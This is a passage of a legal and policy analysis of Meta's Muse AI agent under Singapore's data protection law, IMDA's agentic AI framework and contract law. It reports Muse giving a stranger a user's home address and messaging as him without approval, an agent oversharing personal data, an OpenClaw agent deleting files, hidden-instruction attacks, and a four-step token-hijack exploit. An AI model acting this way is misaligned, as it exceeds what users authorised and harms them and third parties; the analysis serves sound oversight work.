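The reporting rules are in Part 6A of the Act and in PDPC's *Personal Data Protection (Notification of Data Breaches) Regulations 2021* (2021). If Meta is an organisation, it has to follow these steps:

1. Identify a possible data breach. This means unauthorised access, collection, use, disclosure, copying, modification or disposal of personal data. It also covers the loss of a storage device where one of those is likely to follow.
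2. Assess quickly whether it has to report the breach. It does if the breach is likely to cause significant harm to even one person, or if it affects 500 or more people. The PDPC's general guidelines allow about 30 calendar days for this assessment.
3. Tell the PDPC as soon as practicable, and no later than three calendar days after the day on which it decides that the breach is reportable. The report must cover how the breach happened, how many people and what data it affected, and what Meta is doing about it.
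4. Tell the people affected, if the breach is likely to cause them significant harm. They need to know which of their data it involved, what harm could follow and what they can do.

The three days run from the assessment, not the discovery, so weeks could pass between a company learning of a breach and reporting it. If a breach is large but unlikely to harm anyone, the company has to tell only the PDPC. Meta also needn't tell the people affected if it has acted to make significant harm unlikely, or if encryption or a similar measure had already done so. The PDPC can waive the notice to individuals, and the PDPC or certain law enforcement agencies can forbid it.

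Breaches that stay within one organisation are exempt from reporting. If a Meta engineer read Mei Ling's inbox without permission and passed nothing on, Meta wouldn't have to report the breach, even if it had broken section 24 through poor access controls.

The Regulations automatically treat some combinations of data as harmful, including two that an inbox can easily contain. One is a person's full name, alias or official identification number together with an item from a list that includes salary, card numbers, bank account numbers, debts and certain medical conditions. The other is an account name together with the password or code that opens it.

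The medical part of the list is narrow. It includes HIV, schizophrenia and addiction, but covers cancer only indirectly, through information about insurance policies and claims. A leak of Arjun's email about chemotherapy would therefore not automatically count as significantly harmful. Meta would have to assess whether the leak was likely to cause him significant harm, and it could well do so if the email reached his employer.

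### A flaw that exposes 620 inboxes

Suppose a flaw in Meta's cloud lets some users open other users' virtual machines, and the logs show that strangers opened 620 inboxes. Meta discovers this on Monday 4 January 2027 and decides on Tuesday 12 January that the breach is reportable. It must tell the PDPC by Friday 15 January.

The breach affects more than 500 account holders. The Act also counts everyone else whose personal data the breach affected, including people who wrote to the account holders. A breach of just 30 inboxes could therefore affect more than 500 people if each inbox contained personal data about 20 different people.

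Meta must then work out whom to tell. Some of the inboxes will contain payslips or bank details alongside a full name, and some of those details will belong to people who don't use Muse. If Arjun once emailed Mei Ling his full name and account number so that she could pay him back for dinner, he should get a notice too. He might learn from it that a friend had connected her inbox to Muse.

If Meta finds the flaw but reliable logs show that nobody used it, there was probably no data breach, because the definition requires access, disclosure or one of the other listed events. Meta could still have broken section 24 by leaving the flaw open. Without good logs, Meta would be unwise to assume that nobody got in.

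All this assumes that Meta is an organisation. If it were only a data intermediary for the account holders, it would only have to tell those 620 people.

### An email to the wrong Daniel

Mei Ling asks Muse to send her visa documents to Daniel, her travel agent. Muse sends them to another Daniel in her contacts, who once sold her a bicycle. The documents show her full name, passport number and bank account number.

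This is a data breach if the disclosure was "unauthorised", which Part 6A doesn't define. Meta could say that Mei Ling authorised it. She let Muse send email, told it to send these documents and, if Muse asked first as Meta promised, approved the message. Much would depend on what she saw when she approved it. If the screen showed the full address, the mistake looks more like hers. If it showed only "Send documents to Daniel?", she approved sending them to her travel agent, not to the bicycle seller.

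There is a good argument against Meta even though no outsider broke in. Bee Cheng Hiang also meant to send its emails, and the PDPC handled the result as a data breach. Muse had technical permission to send email, but Meta's legal authority to disclose the bank details came from Mei Ling's consent, which covered only the travel agent. IMDA's voluntary Agentic AI Framework also lists data breaches among the harms agents can cause, and notes that agents can leak data or wrongly modify it, according to Latham & Watkins. The framework doesn't interpret the PDPA, so it lends the argument only modest support.

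If an agent sends personal data to the wrong recipient through its own mistake, that is probably an unauthorised disclosure unless the user approved that recipient. The PDPC doesn't appear to have ruled on this.

If it was unauthorised, Meta may have to report it even if only one person was affected. Exposing Mei Ling's name and bank account number together automatically counts as significant harm, so Meta would have to tell both her and the PDPC. Exposing only her name and passport number wouldn't automatically count, because the Regulations use the passport number to establish whose data it is. Meta would then have to assess the risk of identity fraud.

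If the bicycle seller convincingly confirmed that he had deleted the message unread, Meta might not need to notify Mei Ling, but it would still have to report to the PDPC and explain why it hadn't told her. Meta may learn of such a mistake only from the user, so she should tell Meta about it and keep a copy of the approval screen.

### Complaints, directions and undertakings

Mei Ling or Arjun can complain to the PDPC, which can also investigate on its own initiative. It may send a complaint to mediation without either side's consent. If it finds that Meta has broken the Act, it can order Meta under section 48I to stop handling data unlawfully or to destroy data collected unlawfully. Complying could cost Meta more than a fine if it had to rebuild how Muse stores information about people who don't use it. The PDPC can register an order in a District Court, which can then enforce it as its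 own order.

The PDPC can instead accept an undertaking, a written promise to put things right. PDPC's *Undertakings* page explains that the company's plan should fix the immediate breach and any systemic shortcomings. The PDPC considers whether the plan would work and whether the company is ready to carry it out. GrabCar, part of the same group as Muse's partner Grab, is the first company on the published list.

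A company that admits its breach can also ask for a faster decision. Singapore Data Hub, a software supplier, did so after two incidents that affected 698,112 people, according to PDPC's *Singapore Data Hub Pte Ltd* (2025).

### How large a fine could be

The PDPC can fine an organisation only for breaking the Act intentionally or negligently. The PDPC would look at whether Meta was careless in how it designed, tested or supervised Muse, not at what the agent itself "intended".

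Since 1 October 2022, the cap has been 10% of annual turnover in Singapore for organisations whose turnover there exceeds S$10 million, and S$1 million for all others.

| Assumed annual turnover in Singapore | Calculation | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| S$8 million | Fixed cap | S$1 million |
| S$60 million | 10% × S$60 million | S$6 million |
| S$500 million | 10% × S$500 million | S$50 million |

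These turnover figures are invented. The Act takes turnover from the latest audited accounts of the organisation that broke the law, and contains no rule on adding the turnover of the rest of its group. The cap could therefore differ by tens of millions of dollars depending on which Meta company is behind Muse.

Actual fines are much lower. In November 2026 the PDPC fined Courts, an electronics and furniture retailer, S$178,000 over a ransomware attack that affected 946,972 people, or about 19 cents per person. *Courts fined $178,000 for massive data leak* (Lee, 2026) reports that this was the company's third breach of its data protection duties since January 2019. The attack took place in September 2022, just before the higher cap took effect, so the case is a poor guide to how the PDPC might set fines under it. Even so, the fine was less than a fifth of the old S$1 million limit.

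The PDPC must weigh factors including the sensitivity of the data, how long the breach lasted, what the company did to limit the damage and whether a fine would deter others. It must give the company at least 14 days to respond before imposing a fine. Hamzah (2026) reports in *Top law firm Rajah & Tann fined S$247,000 for data breach* that the PDPC had first set the firm's fine at S$317,000. A fined company can ask the PDPC to reconsider, and can then appeal.

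A company's earlier breaches count against it. A full check of Meta's record would cover the PDPC's published decisions and undertakings under the names Meta, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and those of the group's Singapore and overseas companies.

### Claims by individuals

Fines don't compensate victims, but section 48O lets people sue for damages, an injunction or another remedy if they suffer loss or damage directly because an organisation broke certain parts of the Act. Those parts include the duties on consent, security, overseas transfers and breach notification. Data intermediaries also owe the security duty, so Meta could still face some claims even if it proved that it was an intermediary.

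The leading case is *Reed v Bellingham*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2022. After moving from one investment business to another, Alex Bellingham used what he knew about Michael Reed, an investor with his former employer's group, to approach him about new investments. Reed had lost no money, but he worried about what else Bellingham might do with his information, and Bellingham wouldn't promise to stop using it.

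The court held that emotional distress can count as "loss or damage" under the PDPA, but ordinary annoyance doesn't. Nor does losing control of one's data, because almost every breach of the Act involves that. To decide whether distress is serious enough, a court considers factors such as the type of data, how the defendant behaved, the risk of another breach and the effect on the claimant. Reed won an order that barred Bellingham from using Reed's data and required him to destroy it.

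Arjun would have a reasonable claim if poor security let Muse send news of his cancer to his colleagues and he suffered real distress. Mei Ling's claim over the documents the bicycle seller received would be weaker if he deleted them at once and she was merely irritated. Both would have to show that a breach of the Act directly caused their distress. A leak alone doesn't prove a breach, because Meta may have had reasonable security at the time.

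Once the PDPC has decided on a breach, nobody can sue over it under section 48O until the time for appeals has run out. A victim who waits for the decision may get a useful finding against Meta, but the wait could be long. Customers of the retailer Courts waited more than four years for the PDPC's decision.

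## Checking Muse against the framework for AI agents

Meta says Muse follows much of what IMDA recommends for AI agents, but outsiders can confirm only part of that. In Canada, Muse gave a user's home address to a stranger without the user's knowledge. Meta has no legal duty to follow the recommendations, but they are probably the fullest description a Singaporean authority has published of how to run an agent safely.

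### How well the framework fits a consumer product

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), or the Agentic AI Framework, is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. IMDA launched it at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 and announced version 1.5 on 20 May, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It updated the text again on 5 June. The version matters when citing the framework, because IMDA added several of the parts most relevant to Muse in version 1.5, including a case study on OpenClaw and advice to measure how often people reject an agent's requests.

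More than 60 companies commented on version 1.0. IMDA thanks contributors including Google, Microsoft and Grab, but not Meta. It isn't publicly known whether Meta follows the framework, and its absence from the acknowledgements is weak evidence either way.

Most of IMDA's case studies come from workplaces. For example, a bank uses agents to draft memos on where clients' wealth came from, and a data company uses one to run its payroll. There, the employer decides what the agent may do, trains the staff who supervise it and checks how well they supervise. Muse's customers supervise it themselves, and Meta can't require someone like Mei Ling to take training. Meta could check her supervision by timing how quickly she approved each purchase, but it would then be collecting more data about her.

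IMDA divides end users into people who deal with an organisation's agent, such as a customer talking to a service bot, and people who use an agent in their own work, such as a programmer with a coding assistant. It recommends transparency for both groups and also training for the second. Mei Ling is an outside customer, but Muse acts for her and she has to supervise it, much as the programmer does. Applying only the advice on customers would leave out the training she needs on how agents fail.

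IMDA treats a company that develops an agent and then deploys it as both system provider and deployer, so its recommendations for both roles are relevant to Meta.

### Limiting what Muse can do

The first of the framework's four parts is about limiting risk before an agent goes into use. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, which is how freely it can decide how to reach a goal. An agent that can only read one folder has a small action-space even if nobody is watching it.

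Muse's action-space is very large. It has a browser, and IMDA notes that an agent with a browser could do whatever a person could do with one, without needing a purpose-built link to each service. Muse can also write its own connectors to services that offer a programming interface, build its own tools and launch "swarms of subagents", according to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), a technical account by one of the Meta engineers responsible.

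Muse closely matches IMDA's list of risk factors for agents, which includes access to sensitive data, memory that lasts between sessions, contact with outside systems, the ability to change things as well as read them, and complex tasks. These factors don't make Muse unsuitable under the framework, because IMDA asks organisations to weigh the risk against the benefits, reduce it, and then decide whether they can accept what remains.

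To reduce risk, IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires. It also prefers fixed technical limits, such as blocking a tool, over written instructions.

Meta's description of Muse matches the second recommendation well. Sheasha explains that each virtual machine has two separate zones. Muse works in one, with its own file system and restricted network access. Credentials and safety services are in the other. Even full administrator rights inside Muse's zone don't give control of the whole machine. The engineers assumed that Muse would make mistakes and that attackers would reach it through the data it reads, so they tried to limit the damage.

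It is less clear how much of Sentinel consists of fixed rules. Its checks can be exact if they compare a request with a stored permission, as SiliconANGLE describes, but they will sometimes be wrong if they rely on a model to classify an outgoing message as harmless. Meta also runs separate models and classifiers to detect threats such as prompt injection. IMDA accepts such tools for risks that are hard to write down as rules, but it advises adding more monitoring or human review where limits are less reliable.

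Meta leaves the first recommendation, minimum access, largely to the user. Mei Ling can keep Muse's Gmail access read-only, but a user in a hurry may grant every permission Muse requests.

### How much Muse decides for itself

IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. Muse works at different levels depending on the task and the user's settings.

| Level | What the person does | Example with Muse |
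|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | Muse finds a flight and Mei Ling books it herself |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, and can take over at any time | Muse fills in the booking form and asks before paying |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps, or steps in after failures | Muse carries out a class of tasks she authorised earlier and returns if it needs something more |
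| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, but may check afterwards | Muse watches the weather forecast and sends umbrella reminders |

The last level suits umbrella reminders because a wrong one does no harm. For anything more serious, IMDA wants organisations to consider whether they can reverse the action. An agent can rebook a meeting it scheduled for the wrong time, but it can't take back an email to an outsider.

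A test by The Straits Times shows that Muse can't always undo an action that a person could. Koh reports that Muse easily reserved a restaurant table but couldn't cancel it, because it tried to log in to a nonexistent account on the booking platform Chope. A person could have cancelled by phone. Anyone assessing a Connector should therefore check whether Muse itself can undo each action, especially if the seller charges for missed bookings.

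Dayos, an automation company in IMDA's case studies, turned these ideas into a procedure for its IT helpdesk. It scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically check it. The agent handled about 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own. For another 30%, the agent diagnosed the problem and an engineer approved the fix. Dayos did not let the agent handle the remaining 10%, which included security changes.

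Muse's lower-risk and sensitive tasks roughly match the first two groups. It isn't clear whether Muse has a third group, tasks it won't do even if the user agrees. Deleting a whole mailbox would be a good candidate for that group.

### The keyboard sale in Toronto

The clearest public evidence of how Muse's approvals can fall short is a Facebook Marketplace listing from late September 2026. Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews technology, listed a computer keyboard and let Muse handle the sale as an experiment. Within a day, a buyer he didn't know turned up outside his house late at night.

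*An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse agreed a deal on its own and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived, Muse replied "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb knew nothing about this. He and the buyer later made amends, and Meta contacted him to discuss what had gone wrong.

The second part of the framework deals with human accountability, and IMDA recommends in it that a person approve four kinds of action:

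- high-stakes ones, such as editing sensitive data or anything that may create legal liability
- irreversible ones, such as deleting data permanently, sending communications or making payments
- unusual ones, such as entering a system outside the agent's normal work
- any others the user chooses, such as purchases above a certain amount

Muse's messages to the buyer were communications, so they needed approval under IMDA's list. Meta's promise to Singapore users covers only emails and purchases, not a seller's Marketplace messages. In the US, Meta (2026) promised a check before "sensitive actions like" those two, which seems to include giving a stranger a user's home address.

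It isn't clear which permissions Robb had set. If he had let Muse answer buyers freely, Muse may have worked as Meta intended, and the fault is a permission that covers both confirming an item is available and giving out a home address. If he hadn't, one of Meta's checks failed. This was one sale, in another country, a month before the Singapore launch. It shows that the problem can happen but not how often, and Meta may have changed Muse since.

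Meta had already published a relevant rule in October 2025. *Agents Rule of Two*, a Meta security article that IMDA lists as further reading, covers the three things that make an email agent vulnerable to prompt injection: untrusted material, private data, and a way to act or communicate. It recommends that an agent combine no more than two of these in a session unless a person supervises it or there is another reliable check. Muse combined all three for Robb, who wasn't supervising. Meta could reply that Sentinel is the other reliable check, but then Sentinel either approved the message with the address or didn't treat it as something to stop.

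### Approval as a safeguard

Muse could ask for permission more often, but users might then review each request less carefully. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, found that users of its coding agent paid less attention to each permission request as the number of requests grew. Users approved roughly 93% of requests, though most of those requests may have been fine. Anthropic has since automated the safer approvals.

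Meta's executives gave Axios the same reason for letting Muse go ahead with lower-risk tasks. This is consistent with the framework, since IMDA also warns of alert fatigue and of people's tendency to trust a system because it has worked before. But fewer requests help only if users still receive the important ones, so it matters which tasks Meta counts as lower-risk.

IMDA suggests detecting reflexive approval by measuring how often people reject or change what the agent proposes and how long they take to decide. If Muse users approved 99 of every 100 purchases within a second, Meta would have good reason to redesign the approval screen. It isn't publicly known whether Meta tracks either figure. Anthropic's 93% can't stand in for Meta's own numbers, because programmers using a coding agent may behave differently from people buying groceries.

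IMDA also wants requests to be short, easy to understand and clear about the risk. In another of its case studies, a coding assistant from the Chinese technology company Tencent explains complex commands in plain language and mentions any side effects. Robb would have learned what he needed to know from "Accept this offer and give the buyer your home address?" but not from "Accept this offer?"

IMDA suggests that an agent refuse by default if it can't reach its human supervisor. Muse keeps working after people close the app, and Meta says it comes back when it needs approval, which suggests that it waits for an answer. A user can leave a request unanswered to see whether it expires.

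IMDA also asks organisations to make clear who is responsible for what, including in their terms and conditions. Koh reports that Meta warns users at registration to review Muse's work. That advice is reasonable for a draft email but does little for someone in Robb's position, who had no chance to review the message before it went out. Under the framework, the organisation that deploys an agent and the people who oversee it stay accountable for what the agent does, so the warning doesn't shift all of Meta's responsibility to the user.

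### Testing before and after release

The third part of the framework covers technical controls. IMDA recommends testing whether an agent completes its task, follows its rules, uses the right tools in the right order and handles errors. Testers should look at every step, because an agent can reach the right result in an unsafe way. They should also repeat each test, because agents can be inconsistent.

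Sheasha writes that Meta's staff have used Muse since early 2026, that the company attacked it with other agents to find weaknesses, and that a private bug bounty programme paid outside researchers to report flaws. Letting Muse run unattended with access to staff inboxes "didn't always work out as planned". On launch day Meta opened the programme to everyone, with rewards of up to $300,000, including up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single user.

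These are serious measures, and they fit IMDA's advice to keep testing after release, but they don't show how often Muse still goes wrong. An assessor should ask Meta for failure rates, such as how often Muse skips an approval or includes private details that a task doesn't need.

There is reason to worry that agents will share personal details a task doesn't require. Google and three Singapore agencies (CSA, GovTech and IMDA) tested agents that operate a computer and browser, and one task was to help people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agent included personal information that the application didn't require. According to its recorded reasoning, it sometimes considered the details relevant or assumed it had to include everything it had received. In some other tests, hidden instructions led the agent to visit web addresses an attacker had chosen.

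That wasn't Muse, and Muse may do better, but it is the same kind of mistake as mentioning the uncle's surgery to ShopBack in Mei Ling's flight search. An assessor could test for it by planting a medical detail in a dummy inbox, asking Muse to book the same trip 50 times and reading what it sends out. Even if none of the 50 runs leaked the detail, the true leak rate could plausibly be as high as about 6% (the upper 95% confidence limit), which would mean a lot of leaks for a product with millions of users.

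Judged the same way, the Straits Times test is useful but small. Besides failing to cancel the booking, Muse recommended a restaurant that had recently closed, because Google's listing was out of date. IMDA would class both as erroneous actions, which are the mildest evidence against an agent. The restaurant error does show that Muse can rely on an outdated source without checking it, which would matter more if a user asked about visa rules.

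An outside researcher found a more serious flaw. On 21 September Patrick Wardle, founder of the Objective-See Foundation and a former employee of the US National Security Agency, disclosed that malicious software already on a user's Mac could take over Muse. Columbus (2026), in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*, explains how it worked:

1. The malicious software changed an undocumented setting in Muse's Mac app. It needed no special permission from the operating system.
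2. The app then sent its dictation traffic to an address the attacker had chosen.
3. That traffic contained the token that proves to Muse that a command comes from its user.
4. With the token, the attacker could control the agent. In a demonstration, Wardle obtained the location of a linked iPhone in Barcelona and started a Bluetooth scan from it.

Meta removed the setting within a day, more than a month before Muse reached Singapore. That speed counts in Meta's favour, but the attack shows a limit of the design that Sheasha describes. Keeping Muse in a separate cloud zone offers little protection if someone can steal the user's authority from a laptop, because the commands then appear to come from the user.

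### Rollout, records and changes

IMDA advises organisations to release agents gradually, for instance by starting with experienced users, fewer tools, or lower-risk systems. GovTech did this with AI coding assistants, starting with its own employees on less critical systems and blocking connections to outside tools while it prepared the controls for a wider release.

Meta also started with its own staff, then released Muse country by country. In Singapore it is adding some Connectors gradually, CNA reports. But each stage was very large. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Meta also offered email access from the start, although an inbox is among the most sensitive things a person can connect. Singapore benefited from getting Muse later, because the Mac flaw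 and the keyboard sale were already known by then.

The list of planned actions is the most valuable part of the audit trail Meta promises, because a user can still stop those actions. IMDA also recommends that nobody be able to delete the record of a failure, but Meta hasn't made clear whether Muse, the user or an attacker with the user's token could alter the trail.

IMDA recommends that organisations keep a central list of their agents and what each may do, but Columbus found that corporate security teams had no central view of what Muse could reach. Employers might therefore have to ask staff, or check the connected services, to find out whether anyone has connected a work account to Muse.

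IMDA's advice on changes to an agent may be the hardest for Muse to meet. IMDA recommends that organisations decide in advance which changes, such as model updates or modified tools, call for a fresh review. Sheasha describes Muse as an agent that "builds its own tools, and edits itself". If Mei Ling's Muse writes a new connector overnight, it is no longer exactly the agent that Meta tested. Sentinel should still check what leaves the machine, but it is unclear whether a tool that Muse has written gets its own review.

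### What users learn about Muse

The last part of the framework concerns end users. IMDA recommends telling them what the agent can do, what data it uses, what they are responsible for and who to contact if it malfunctions. Users should also be able to set their own rules for what needs approval.

Meta covers much of this with its warning at registration, the settings for each account and Sheasha's long technical article, which few ordinary users will read. It also let people try Muse in person at New Bahru, a retail complex in Singapore, on 21 and 22 November. DANAMIC's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Free to Test at New Bahru* (2026) suggested bringing a real task, such as booking a reunion dinner. Trying an agent before connecting an inbox is a sensible way to learn what it does, but nothing in the publicity suggests that the event taught people how agents fail.

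There are two gaps. TIME's findings suggest that users may not realise how detailed Muse's memory files are. It is also unclear whom a user in Singapore should contact when Muse does something wrong. Meta contacted Robb after his posts about the sale had spread widely, but most users can't reach that many people.

IMDA also recommends telling people at the point of interaction that they are dealing with an agent. The advice is meant for an organisation's own customers, but the reason for it applies equally to the man who came for the keyboard, who received messages from Robb's account and had no obvious way to know that Robb hadn't written them. Separate identities for agents would help. Koh reports that the American retailer Walmart will soon let customers create agent profiles, which keep an agent's purchases separate from their own.

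### The OpenClaw case study

In May 2026 IMDA published a case study on how to deploy OpenClaw, drawing on the experience of GovTech, CSA, Grab and Microsoft. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people message through apps such as Telegram and Slack, and it is the closest thing to Muse that IMDA has examined in detail. OpenClaw's developers launched it with limited security controls. Axios reports that Summer Yue, who works at Meta, described on X how an OpenClaw agent deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email.

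The table sets IMDA's main recommendations for OpenClaw beside what is known about Muse.

| IMDA's advice for OpenClaw | Muse |
|---|---|
| Don't use it as it comes for sensitive data or financial transactions | Reading inboxes and buying things are central uses, but Meta has added protections that OpenClaw lacked |
| Use several agents with narrow jobs, not one "all-powerful" agent | One agent for most of a person's life, with separate permissions for each account |
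| Keep it off devices that hold sensitive data | It runs in Meta's cloud, though the Mac flaw shows that a device can still expose it |
| Enforce human approval through the system, because an agent can bypass or forget a written instruction | Sentinel does this, by Meta's account |
| Give the agent its own identity and credentials | It can have its own email address, but it also acts through the user's accounts |
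| Try forbidden actions before deployment, to see whether the limits hold | Users can do this themselves |
| Log every action and don't leave the agent unsupervised for long | It keeps a record, but working while the user is away is one of its selling points |

Muse does well on engineering and badly on supervision. Much of IMDA's advice on OpenClaw makes up for protections that the software lacked, and Meta has built many of those into Muse. But the advice against leaving an agent unsupervised for long periods applies even when the software is well protected. It conflicts with what Meta is selling, because an agent that needs constant watching saves little time. A user can compromise by letting Muse do research unattended but send messages and make payments only when she is available.

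The advice to try forbidden actions is the easiest to follow. Mei Ling could set Gmail to read-only and then tell Muse to email her second address. If a message arrives, the limit doesn't work. If Muse doesn't send the email, she should check whether the account's setting blocked it or the model just didn't try. She could then ask again in different words and repeat the test after a major update.

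### The guidelines for chatbots

In July 2026 IMDA also issued transparency guidelines for generative AI chatbots. They may apply to Muse, depending on what counts as a chatbot. Muse is partly one, since it answers messages that people type in an app or in WhatsApp. Meta could argue that Muse is a different kind of product because it takes actions, and that the Agentic AI Framework is the right guide. That argument is weaker for Muse's conversations, where users need to know the same things about it as about any chatbot.

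It is unclear whether Meta has adopted the guidelines for Muse or for its ordinary chatbot. A reader could check how IMDA defines the products it covers, whether it mentions agents, and whether Meta has published the recommended information for Muse by name. A disclosure about the ordinary chatbot wouldn't be enough, because that chatbot doesn't read people's email.

### The results and what a failure would mean

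The ratings below are based on Meta's descriptions except where the table mentions outside evidence. "Unknown" means that the public evidence doesn't show whether Meta follows the recommendation.

| IMDA's recommendation | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the damage if the agent fails | Met, if Meta's description is accurate | Muse runs in a separate zone without direct access to credentials |
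| Give minimum access | Partly met | Users can restrict each account, but Muse has a browser and can write its own connectors |
| Prefer fixed limits to instructions | Partly met | Permissions are fixed limits; how much Sentinel relies on a model's judgment is unclear |
| Give the agent its own identity | Partly met | It can have its own email address, but it messaged Robb's buyer as Robb |
| Get approval for irreversible actions | Partly met | Meta promises it for emails and purchases; Muse gave out Robb's address without his knowledge |
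| Make approval requests clear | Unknown | It depends on what each screen shows |
| Guard against approval fatigue | Partly met | Muse asks less often about lower-risk tasks; no known measurements |
| Test before release | Partly met | Meta used several methods, but failure rates aren't established |
| Keep testing after release | Met | The bug bounty is open to anyone, and Meta fixed the Mac flaw within a day |
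| Release gradually | Partly met | Staff came first, then one market after another, but with email access and millions of users |
| Keep records that nobody can delete | Partly met | Users get an audit trail; whether anyone can alter it is unclear |
| Review significant changes | Unknown | Muse can build tools and edit itself |
| Inform users | Partly met | Meta gives warnings and settings, but users may not know about the memory files |
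| Name people to contact | Unknown | The contact for users in Singapore isn't established |

IMDA can't fine Meta or withdraw Muse from sale over any of these ratings. A failure would count as evidence in a case under another law only if it was related to the harm. Suppose Muse gave out the home address of a user in Singapore, as it did Robb's. The PDPC would ask whether she had consented to the disclosure and whether Meta's safeguards were reasonable. IMDA's advice to get approval before sending communications would help show that the risk was known and that a precaution existed. Its advice on gradual release would probably be irrelevant.

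Meta could answer that IMDA wrote the framework mainly for workplaces, calls it a living document and expects organisations to adapt it. These points are fair, but they would be more convincing if Meta could show that it had considered the recommendation and chosen an alternative at least as safe.

Other companies can act sooner than a regulator. An employer could refuse to let staff connect work accounts until Meta lets it see what Muse can access. Grab, which contributed to the framework and is one of Muse's partners, could make some of the recommendations a condition of its Connector. If Meta advertised that Muse followed the framework when it didn't, the claim could be misleading under consumer protection law, even though the framework is voluntary.

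## Purchases: when the user is bound and who bears the loss

If a user approves a purchase in Muse, the contract almost certainly binds her, even if she approved the wrong thing. The law is less settled when Muse buys without asking. A seller that had no reason to suspect a problem may be able to keep the money. The user would then have to try to recover it from her bank or Meta. Her best argument against Meta would be that it promised Muse would always ask before buying.

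No Singapore court appears to have ruled on a purchase by a personal AI agent, so these answers come from general contract law, payment rules and consumer law.

### How Muse pays, and who the seller is

When Meta launched Muse in the UK in November, it said that each purchase needs separate approval, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a payment method (GeekRadar, *Meta launches Muse in the UK*, 2026). Its promise to users in Singapore is similar but less detailed.

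Muse has at least three ways to pay. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* reports that Juozas Kaziukėnas, an entrepreneur, found them in the product's code on the day of the US launch:

- **Browser:** Muse types the card details into the shop's own payment form, as a person would.
- **Shopify:** Muse sends the order directly to a shop that runs on Shopify's software, probably through its Shop Pay checkout.
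- **Link:** Muse pays with Stripe's digital wallet.

Each one shows the user an "Allow" or "Deny" choice first. She can also turn down all three and finish the purchase on the shop's website.

More than a million businesses accept Link directly, according to Stripe. At other businesses, Link provides a single-use card that works only for the approved purchase. The user approves the total in the chat. In the UK, Muse supports both Link and Shop Pay, but it isn't established that users in Singapore can pay with either. They may be using an ordinary saved card in the browser, which gives less protection because it can pay for a S$2,000 ticket that a single-use card limited to S$900 can't.

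Link's insurance is also uncertain outside the US. PPC Land found a Link help page with limits of £500 for damage, loss or theft, £250 for no-fee returns, £500 for price drops and £1,000 for a refund guarantee. The limits were in pounds although Muse was then available only in North America, and a banner said the feature wasn't available in the reader's region. Most of this cover is designed for goods, so it might not apply to a flight even if it were available in Singapore.

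Payments can also fail. In a test reported in PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Can’t Order a Pizza Without Help*, none of three attempted purchases went through. After a failed payment, a user should check her card account before telling Muse to try again, or she could end up buying two tickets.

The seller is normally not Meta, ShopBack or the payment company. On Shopee or Lazada the seller is often an independent trader, and a travel agency may sell a ticket on an airline's behalf. The confirmation email usually shows which company to ask for a refund.

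### Whether the user has agreed to buy

Singapore courts use an objective test for agreement. They ask how a reasonable person in the other party's position would have understood a party's words and conduct, and they generally ignore what that party privately meant. If an airline's website receives an order with Mei Ling's name, passport number and card details, it looks like an order from Mei Ling. If Muse used the browser to place it, the airline may have no way of knowing that software filled in the form.

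Muse is software, so it can't be Mei Ling's agent in the legal sense, meaning someone with authority to make contracts for her. Only a person or a body with legal personality, such as a company, can be a legal agent. Muse can't hold authority, owe Mei Ling duties or pay compensation if it exceeds its instructions. An airline could sue a human assistant who bought a ticket without authority, but it can't sue Muse, so the loss has to fall on the user, the seller or Meta.

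Meta is a company, so it could be the user's legal agent. It advertises to users that Muse can "negotiate on their behalf", so a user might argue that Meta agreed to act for her and had to stay within her instructions. Meta would probably answer that it supplies a tool and never agreed to represent anyone. The terms that users accept would matter a great deal.

Under section 15 of the Electronic Transactions Act 2010, a contract isn't invalid merely because no human reviewed each step that an automated system took. This applies whether a person deals with a website or two automated systems deal with each other, so Mei Ling can't escape a contract just because Muse filled in the form and the airline's computer accepted it. But section 15 doesn't determine whose contract it is, so she could still argue that Muse's order wasn't hers.

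Under section 16, a person who makes an input error, such as typing "20" instead of "10", can withdraw the mistaken part if the other side's automated system gave her no chance to correct it. She must also report the error as soon as possible after learning of it, and must not have received any material benefit from what she bought.

This rarely helps a Muse user. Most booking sites show a summary before payment, which is a chance to correct the error. The section also concerns errors that a person makes in a message to the seller's system. If Mei Ling typed the wrong date into her chat with Muse, her error was in a message to Meta's system. If Muse chose the wrong date, no person made an input error.

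### Mistakes, and Quoine v B2C2

A contract that looks valid can still be void for mistake. When only one side is mistaken, the contract is void at common law only if the mistake is about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake.

The leading Singapore example is *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 2005. An online shop accidentally priced a S$3,854 laser printer at S$66, and six buyers ordered 1,606 of them. The court found that the buyers knew the price was a mistake, so the shop didn't have to deliver.

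In *Quoine v B2C2*, decided in 2020, the Court of Appeal applied this rule to trades between computer programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software. B2C2's programmer had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether for when the program couldn't find enough other orders to calculate a normal price. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off the exchange's supply of market prices. Some of B2C2's orders then went through at about 250 times the market rate.

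Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the traders on the other side had bought by mistake. But B2C2's software couldn't know anything, and no human at B2C2 had watched the trades.

The majority looked instead at the programmer's state of mind from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. It asked whether he knew that only a mistaken person would ever accept such a price, and whether he meant to profit from the mistake. He had chosen the price as a precaution and didn't foresee these trades, so the contracts stood. Quoine had therefore broken its agreement by reversing them.

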